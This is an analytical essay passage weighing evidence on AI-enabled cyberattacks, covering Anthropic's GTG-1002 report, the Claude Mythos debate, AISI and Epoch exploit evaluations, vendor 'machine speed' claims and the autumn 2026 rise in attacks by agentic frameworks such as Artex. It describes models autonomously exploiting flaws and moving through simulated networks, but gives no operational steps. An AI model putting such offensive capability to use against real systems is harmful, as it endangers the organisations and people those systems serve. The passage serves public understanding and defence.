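Other organisations soon described the case more cautiously than Anthropic had. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous". In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, listed it as a real case of semi-autonomous hacking and attributed the 80 to 90% figure to "one AI developer". The review found no reports of AI carrying out an attack from start to finish without people. It also left open whether AI had made cyberattacks more common or severe overall, since better detection could explain some of the increase.

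CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written after Anthropic announced its more powerful Claude Mythos model in April 2026, called the campaign "genuinely significant" but described autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational". It considered the breach of nine Mexican government agencies more representative. There, one skilled hacker directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), citing Anthropic's own report, asserted that GTG-1002 had "settled a question that had been theoretical until then". All of these accounts relied on Anthropic for information about the campaign, so their agreement that it happened adds little evidence.

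In June 2026, Anthropic released a few more details in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compared 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 had used Claude for 30 known hacking techniques, compared with a median of 16, and received the highest possible risk score, 100. Anthropic devised the scale and counted the model's contribution towards the score, so the score cannot confirm how much Claude did. The comparison does show that the campaign was unusual. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 had. That share may not be typical, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse.

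Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave outsiders much more to check. It included indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, for five of the six hacking groups it described. One of the five was a Russian espionage group, and Microsoft had already described one of that group's methods in a July report. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the break-ins, though not necessarily its account of what AI did in them. The Russian group's inclusion also shows that Anthropic was willing to publish indicators for a group it linked to a state.

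Anthropic wrote that attackers of every kind it had investigated now used the method it had described in November 2025. Some operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, although people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. If this is accurate, Anthropic correctly predicted that the method would spread, and the CSIS description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" was already becoming outdated. But Anthropic also wrote that these cases "aren't typical misuse", and that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

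Anthropic still published no indicators for GTG-1002. It now attributed the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, without saying whether it had become less confident.

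## Claude Mythos and the charge of fear-based marketing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called this fear-based marketing. The dispute reminded some people of 2019, when OpenAI withheld a far weaker model. Outsiders could test Mythos, but they had not been able to check Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Their results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was much better than earlier models at turning software flaws into attacks, but are less clear on whether it was much better at finding the flaws.

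### The precedent of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

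Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) describes the theory that a model would get more press coverage if it sounded dangerous, and that this would make OpenAI's safety work look more valuable. The Next Web reported a complaint from the researcher Matt Gardner that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, joked that people should perhaps stop making babies, since any new human might spread fake news. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing up the hints.

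OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

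These findings do not show whether the delay prevented misuse or whether there was little to prevent. Several researchers copied GPT-2 in whole or in part during those months, so the delay would not have stopped a determined group. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt, even if they doubted that GPT-2 was especially risky.

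### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, or security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also claimed that Mythos could write exploits, programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take control of it. An attacker needs to be able to do both, but people often confused finding flaws with exploiting them in the later debate.

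*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, compares Mythos with the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but when the researchers asked it to exploit them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, they got 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

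The search for new flaws was simple. The researchers gave copies of Mythos different files from the same program and asked each to find a vulnerability. They then asked another copy whether the resulting report was real and interesting. One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, though Carlini and colleagues said it was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

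Carlini and colleagues could describe few other cases, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes for some of the secret flaws and exploits. A hash is a short code computed from a document that changes if the document does. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had exactly that text in April.

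A hash is a real commitment, and Anthropic had offered nothing like it in the GTG-1002 report. But it cannot show how serious a flaw is, and it covers only the flaws that Anthropic chose. Anthropic's promise to reveal each document within 135 days is also weaker than it looks, because the 135 days start only when Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers.

Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It aimed to let defenders fix their software before other developers produced similar models. It promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once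 the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

### Bomb shelters

Altman compared Anthropic's approach to telling people that a bomb is about to fall on them and then offering to sell them a shelter. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a reason to belittle its new model. OpenAI had faced a similar accusation over GPT-2.

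The comparison is partly fair, because Anthropic had built the model it was warning about and had defences to sell. Its May progress report on Glasswing promoted Claude Security, a new product that scans business customers' code for flaws. But the comparison implies that nobody would need a shelter if Anthropic had not built the bomb, whereas Anthropic had argued that other developers would soon have similar models. OpenAI had one within a month. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that OpenAI was giving vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, and that a source familiar with this version considered it roughly equal to Mythos. OpenAI was more open than Anthropic in that it also sold a more restricted GPT-5.5 to the public, but it too kept the version most useful for hacking from ordinary customers.

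LeCun, who had left Meta by then, was blunter than Altman. TelecomLive quoted him as writing "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He was replying to a post by Aisle, which sells AI tools that compete with Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The post claimed that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. But the claim concerned flaws that Anthropic had already made public, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

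In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but admitted that he had not been able to use it. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who found it suspicious that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody could evaluate. Marcus also praised Anthropic's restraint in not releasing Mythos. He concluded that governments should oversee releases because the public could not separate real concern from advertising, an argument that does not depend on whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

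Some of the exaggeration came from other people repeating Anthropic's claims in stronger terms, as happened with Onfido's deepfake figures. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told viewers in April that Mythos was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew that line in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Anthropic had reported flaws in every major operating system, but it had not shown that Mythos could combine enough of them to break into any fully updated computer. Wiblin also noted that only the best government hackers had ever broken into iPhones remotely.

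### Tests by the British government

One organisation, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), could evaluate Mythos. AISI, which tests advanced AI models, had access before the announcement and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It first gave Mythos "capture-the-flag" challenges, which require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

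AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment.

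The Last Ones is easier than many real networks. It had no active defenders and lacked common security software, and Mythos was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The exercise also assumed that the attacker already had a way in. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. That conclusion is narrower than Anthropic's warning of severe consequences for economies and national security. The finding is still serious, because many real organisations have weak defences.

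### Two versions under one name

AISI's first results came from an early snapshot of Mythos saved during development. The Glasswing partners received a stronger version on 7 April. Both were called Claude Mythos Preview, and people who cited different tests were sometimes arguing about different models.

GPT-5.5's scores added to the confusion. Axios reported that the model had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10, the same as for the early Mythos. A reader comparing these scores could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had restricted a model no better than one OpenAI was selling to the public. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that the newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

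If two equally capable models each had a 45% chance of completing The Last Ones on each attempt, their scores over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The gap between 6 and 3 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer Mythos was better than GPT-5.5. The results on Cooling Tower also favor Mythos, since GPT-5.5 never completed it.

AISI's shorter tests could not distinguish between the models because both did too well. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models were well above that trend. This supports Anthropic's warning that AI hacking was improving quickly, but it shows the improvement in OpenAI's model as well.

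### Seven months ahead of trend

The broadest outside review came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into one index. On this index, the April version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

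Epoch concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in writing exploits and much better at it than GPT-5.5. The intervals overlap, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two new and harder tests that support this conclusion. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos exploited 21 of them to run arbitrary code. No other model did this under the same conditions, and the best result from any other setup was 2. The second test, ExploitGym, contains 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. Within a two-hour limit, and with some common protections turned off, Mythos exploited 157 (17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (2%).

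Epoch's review is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which helped develop both tests and ran its own models' trials. The academics who worked on ExploitBench did check the results and the full records of Mythos's actions. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, wrote that Mythos had carried out an attack plan that he and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complex. Epoch's index also includes an Anthropic-designed test of attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency. But AISI's simulations also contributed to the high score, and Anthropic had no part in scoring them.

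### More flaws, or more searching?

One piece of evidence on finding flaws is Epoch's count of the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had recorded in a public catalogue. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

But the organisations were also spending much more on the search. Carlini and colleagues had run Mythos on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000. At that price, $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. OpenAI was also investing in a similar effort. Companies that search ten times as hard could find three times as many flaws without any improvement in their tools. Epoch therefore could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

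Wiblin estimated that Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025. The monthly figure rose to about 65 in February and March 2026, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with new software to direct the search, and to 423 in April. Mozilla found 271 flaws while testing Mythos. The second increase was much larger than the first, which suggests that the new model mattered. But nobody can separate the model's contribution from that of the extra effort without knowing how many searches Mozilla ran each month.

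The best-known evidence against Anthropic came from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. The access never came, but someone who already had it scanned curl and sent him the report. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Epoch counts the other four as false positives, but Stenberg counted only three, because they described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and called the fourth an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing".

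Curl was an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. Epoch suggested that these tools had already found every vulnerability Mythos could otherwise have found. The Mythos report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any mistakes.

Later events at curl weaken this explanation. By the end of May, a few weeks after the scan, Stenberg's team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, a record for the project. Some reports may have arrived before the scan, but researchers using other tools apparently kept finding flaws that Mythos had missed. One scan run by a third party may not show what Mythos could do with more time, but the result is hard to reconcile with a great leap in the ability to find flaws.

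Stenberg's account is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole alarm was marketing. Curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and he wrote that researchers were now using AI "extensively and effectively". He was working so much that his wife had become worried about him. He had found little special about Mythos, but he agreed with Anthropic that AI had become very good at finding security flaws. He warned that if a project did not use AI to look for its flaws, attackers would.

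Bruce Schneier went further than Stenberg in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project a "fantastic PR move" and saying it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch's evidence does not settle that question, but it suggests that Mythos raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. Schneier had a stronger case when he objected that Anthropic expected people to trust numbers they could not check.

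### Ten thousand serious flaws

The numbers he objected to came from Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The report's best-supported results came from a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

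In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, and suggested that thousands of other serious flaws would follow if this rate held. The rate was lower for the larger group, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lower figure.

The software's maintainers were harder to convince. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws almost five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and so gains when companies need help judging them. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers agreed with between 47% and 56% of the model's serious ratings. Maintainers may sometimes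 play down flaws in their own work, but they know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

Garrity also found that only 202 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings, or fewer than 1%, appeared in the ledger as fixed. This is a poor measure of how well Mythos finds flaws, because fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. People had to check each one first. Anthropic had warned about this bottleneck in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported and some were asking it to slow down. But the low figure matters for Glasswing's purpose, because finding a flaw doesn't make software safer if the maintainer doesn't know about it.

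The ledger had other faults. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, more than twice as many as the ledger. The ledger also contained 245 reports that Anthropic had withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt that more than 90% of the findings were real. The withdrawn reports made up 9% of the ledger, about what would be expected from Anthropic's error rate, but Anthropic had screened many of its reports before sending them, which should have removed most of the errors. Garrity could raise these objections only because Anthropic had published the ledger.

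### Release and withdrawal

In its May report, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. On 9 June, 18 days later, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. ForkLog reported that Fable was built on the same base as Claude Mythos 5, an updated model that remained restricted and lacked some of Fable's safety limits. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), explained that Fable's safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic may have been close to finishing these safeguards in May, when it promised a general release "in the near future". Someone who suspected marketing could also see a familiar sales pattern, in which a company makes a product famous by withholding it and then sells it.

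The next event fits that pattern less well. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

If Anthropic's warnings were only advertising, they should have increased sales at little cost, so the withdrawal would be surprising. But companies can misjudge the effect of their advertising. A firm that exaggerated a danger to attract customers, and frightened the government by mistake, would have suffered the same loss as a firm that meant every word. A costly signal is an act that is more believable because it would be expensive for someone insincere, and the loss would be one only if Anthropic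 had knowingly accepted the risk. It had some reason to expect trouble, since by 7 April it was already discussing the model's offensive abilities with American officials. A company interested only in publicity would have had good reason to discuss those abilities only through its press office.

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos off the general market from April to June is better evidence of sincerity, because it was voluntary. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 for part of that time. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the company gave up. Glasswing's credits also introduced some of the world's largest companies to a product they would later have to pay for, and cost Anthropic only what it spent on computing, which may have been well below their face value. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger, three-tier access programme for security professionals.

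The direct cost of the June withdrawal is just as uncertain. Anthropic had planned to let subscribers use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so it lost little immediate revenue from them for more than half of the withdrawal. It did lose sales to businesses that pay by use. Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, was also constrained. At the government's request, it initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

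## "Machine speed" attacks and the rise in attacks of autumn 2026

The tests of Mythos measured what an AI model could do to a simulated company, but not how often criminals used AI against real ones. Security vendors said that criminals were already using AI widely. They claimed that attackers now moved at "machine speed" because of AI, and that defenders needed AI of their own to stop them. In September 2026 Marcus Hutchins, who had laughed at the MIT ransomware paper, replied that neither claim was true. Attacks then rose sharply, and British and American agencies linked many of them to AI. Their reports support much of the claim about speed, but not the claim that defenders need AI to stop the attacks.

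An executive at GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, wrote a TechRadar article titled *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*. Darktrace, which sells AI that detects attacks, calls detection and containment at machine speed "critical" for protecting AI systems, but also warns that misplaced trust in such tools can become a risk. Hutchins summarised the vendors as saying of AI attacks that "only AI can stop them", which is a stronger claim than either of these.

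### What CrowdStrike counted

The security firm CrowdStrike published some of the most precise figures for the first part. In its *Global Threat Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) measured "breakout time", the period between a criminal's first access to a network and the move to another system on it. The average fell to 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike described this as a 65% increase in speed, which implies that the average fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes in 2024 (29 × 1.65).

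Breakout time shows how quickly a defender has to react, but not whether the attacker used AI, since a person with a stolen administrator's password can also move fast. The fastest breakout, at 27 seconds, was a single case. A firm that investigates more break-ins each year will tend to find a faster one, even if attackers in general have not become faster.

The third figure was a rise of 89%, which CrowdStrike described in two ways. The subheading of its press release was "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" (CrowdStrike, 2026), but a passage that TechRadar quoted said "AI-enabled adversaries increased operations by 89%". The second wording covers all operations by the groups that CrowdStrike labelled as users of AI. The MIT paper had the same fault. If those groups carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, the rise is 89% even if AI played a part in only five attacks each year. Neither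 wording gives the number of attacks.

TechRadar, citing CrowdStrike, also attributed the hackers' speed to generative AI, but none of the three figures shows this. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals, and 87% said they were seeing more AI-driven threats. That does not show it either, because people who defend networks often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

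### Hutchins's reply

Hutchins replied on his website, MalwareTech, with *Machine Speed is a lie*. He began with the history of automated attacks. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Even an empty web server can receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. Hutchins thinks executives who talk of millions of daily attacks are usually counting these attempts. Brito and Watkins had suspected the same of the Pentagon's figures.

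Hutchins recognised that this history does not fully rebut the vendors' claims. Worms automate the first break-in, but in the most damaging ransomware attacks people still do most of the next stage, moving through the network to look for an administrator's password. Vendors who speak of machine speed usually mean that AI will automate this stage. Hutchins replied that an ordinary script could do it on most networks. He believes criminals have not bothered to write one because their attacks already succeed often enough.

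He also argued against CrowdStrike from its own graph, which showed the average breakout time falling from 2021, before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Something other than chatbots must therefore have caused the early part of the fall. But the graph has only five yearly averages, and only those for 2021 and 2022 come from before ChatGPT. That single drop cannot show how far the time would have fallen later without AI.

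His most important claim was that AI-run attacks were still "extremely rare". He wrote that most criminals want whatever is cheap and good enough, and that they can rent malware, phishing kits and access to company networks from other criminals. News coverage makes AI-run attacks seem more common than they are, because any attack that involves AI makes headlines, as the PromptLock experiment did, while ordinary phishing does not. He added that Mythos had usually failed to take over the AI Security Institute's undefended network, though that was true only of the early version.

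Hutchins then questioned the remedy of using AI to read alarms faster. If an attacker breaks out after 29 minutes, and a company needs 30 minutes after an alarm to lock the stolen accounts and isolate the infected machines, the company will still be too slow even if an AI system reads the alarm in a thousandth of a second. According to Hutchins, much of the delay comes after the alarm, while managers discuss whether to interrupt a service. However, a company that can isolate a machine in two minutes but takes an hour to read its alarms would gain a great deal from faster reading, and Hutchins accepted that any accurate speed-up would help.

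He recommended measures that most companies could already take. They could set their existing software to isolate a computer and lock its user's account automatically after types of alarm that are rarely false. They could also give every computer a different administrator password and block unnecessary connections between computers. He called AI defence "nothing but a hypothesis" because there were too few real AI attackers to test it on.

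Hutchins was better placed to judge than most critics because he had studied criminal groups for more than a decade and had seen the source code and internal systems of some of the largest. But he gave no count of attacks with or without AI, so readers had to trust his experience, much as they have to trust a vendor's. He was not a neutral observer either. He had made many of the same points in a keynote speech at Zero Trust World, a conference named after an approach to security in which no user or device is trusted by default, and vendors sell products for that approach too. He said he would change his mind if major AI attacks began, and promised to be "the first to raise the alarm".

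### From September to December

British officials at first reported much the same as Hutchins. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

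Three weeks later, in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Developers originally designed these programs to test an organisation's own defences. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the officials as saying the change was in how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers could work.

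The NCSC tied the rise to AI more firmly than the vendors had, because it identified the tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency named Artex as the most prominent and listed five others. But neither Johnson nor Martin gives a number of attacks, so the size of the "marked" rise is unclear. The starting date is also hard to reconcile with what officials had said on 3 November. Investigators may have needed weeks to recognise the tools. The two statements may also have been about different things, since the attacks described on 24 November used old weaknesses, not the newly discovered flaws that had worried officials earlier.

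CrowdStrike had better evidence by November than in February. Eric Loui, one of its analysts, told a conference that the firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI. He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker chose the target, asked a model to find a way in, and gave it hardly any further instructions. After 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw. Loui's account separates what the AI did from what the person did, which the 89% figure does not.

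The largest measured increase was in Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the website Nippon.com, gives a figure of fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 reports a day in October, compared with 10 in September and fewer than 7 in the spring.

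These figures count reports, which may be filed long after the break-in. One break-in at a contractor may also lead many of its clients to report a breach, and a December headline, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests that this could explain part of the increase. But the count leaves out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true total was probably higher.

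Japan's figures are much weaker evidence about AI. Xinhua's account of the figures does not mention AI. On 12 October, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) said only that the attacks "are believed to have begun to use" AI. By 7 November, *Double Trouble* was describing many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools".

Security firms reported a rise in many countries. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to break-ins, sell technology or insure against attacks. Most had seen far more breaches in October, and many put the increase at 30% to 100%. Kroll reported 72% more incidents than a year earlier, and Booz Allen Hamilton 27%. The Israeli firm Sygnia said it had turned away as many victims on one day as in the first half of the year.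 Some of the largest increases were in requests for help, such as GuidePoint Security's fivefold rise in calls from regular customers. Frightened customers may ask for help more often even if attackers do not succeed more often.

All these companies benefit when people think attacks are surging, so reports that go against that impression are valuable evidence. Sophos and Huntress said their incident counts had not changed from a year earlier. Rapid7's count was up 41%, but the number of severe incidents it handled had not risen, and its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. These reports suggest that the rise was uneven and perhaps concentrated in less serious break-ins. Kobie (2026) left them out of the first line of *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* and wrote there that breaches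 had doubled, the top of the range that many firms gave.

The FBI provided the evidence that outsiders could use most easily. On 5 December, its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. An executive order requires the agency to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so the title is not a claim about machines far cleverer than people.

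*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) counts 102 internet addresses in the FBI's list of those the attackers had used. The FBI also described traces that Artex leaves, such as the label "artex-auth-pentest" in its requests to websites. An organisation that finds this label in its records has fairly direct evidence of the tool, although the FBI warned that attackers can change such labels. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 had given the public no comparable details. But the FBI named no victims or culprits and did not say how many attacks there had been. CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. The two agencies therefore established that such attacks were happening in several sectors, but not what share of all attacks they made up.

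### A real threat and an unproven remedy

By December AI-assisted attacks were no longer "extremely rare", at least in the experience of the British and American agencies. Hutchins had expected attacks to keep evolving and speeding up as they had for decades. Japan's daily breach reports rose fivefold between September and October, a much more abrupt change than he had expected, whatever the cause. He may have been right about the attacks he could see when he wrote, since British officials had not noticed a rise either, but his account was out of date within about two months.

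His argument from the AI Security Institute's test became outdated just as quickly. On 1 December the NCSC announced in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI had again become much better at hacking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest simulated network the Institute had built, which contained no planted flaws.

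CrowdStrike's figures described 2025, so a wave of AI attacks in late 2026 cannot show that AI caused the fall in breakout times the year before.

The second part of the vendors' claim had much less support. The NCSC wrote that basic good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. None of the weaknesses were new, and the attackers' tools were noisy enough on a network for defenders to detect them easily, although later tools might be quieter. After the December test, the NCSC still told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

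Dave Chismon, one of the three officials who wrote the November post, had argued in September that defenders cannot simply copy attackers. His piece for the NCSC, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), describes an attacker's problems as largely technical. An AI attacker can tell whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does it little harm. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and a mistaken action can shut down the systems they are trying to protect. Chismon concluded that AI agents were not ready to be relied on for defence and that organisations should keep improving their security "the traditional way". His caution is more credible because the NCSC is developing AI defences itself. Futurescot describes the NCSC's plan for AI agents that would detect and contain break-ins at machine speed.

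The NCSC's "nearly everything" is a judgement, though, not an experimental result. After almost any break-in, an investigator can name a basic measure that would have stopped it, so the judgement is about as hard to refute as the security advice that Herley criticised. Organisations had also known about many of these measures for years without adopting them. AI might help them catch up, as it had helped Mozilla find flaws in Firefox. The autumn's evidence counts against the claim that only AI can stop these attacks, but it does not show that AI is useless for defence.

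The FBI advised organisations to set their systems to revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review those decisions afterwards. This does not require a language model. Hutchins had given almost the same advice, although he and the FBI disagreed about how common AI attacks were.

Grigg's formula shows why evidence of a threat cannot prove that a remedy works. If the yearly chance of an attack in the earlier example rises from 2% to 10%, the value of the product that halves both cost and chance rises from $15,000 to $75,000 a year, but a product that reduces neither is still worth nothing. The breach counts and official warnings of autumn 2026 are evidence about the chance of an attack. To learn how much an AI defence reduces the cost or the chance, someone would have to compare break-ins at similar organisations with and without it, or run the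 same AI attacker against networks with and without it. Hutchins had said that such products were untested because real AI attackers were so scarce, but since the autumn vendors can no longer use that scarcity to explain why they have no results.

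## Extinction warnings and the charge of regulatory capture

Breach reports and police figures can eventually show whether a warning about cyberattacks was right, but no comparable evidence yet exists for the warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Some of the people who give that warning run the companies that build AI. Critics suspect them of using it to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from the harm AI already does, and to bring about regulation that only large firms can afford. Unlike the prediction of extinction, each of these suspicions can be checked against how companies and people outside them behave.

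### From criti-hype to regulatory capture

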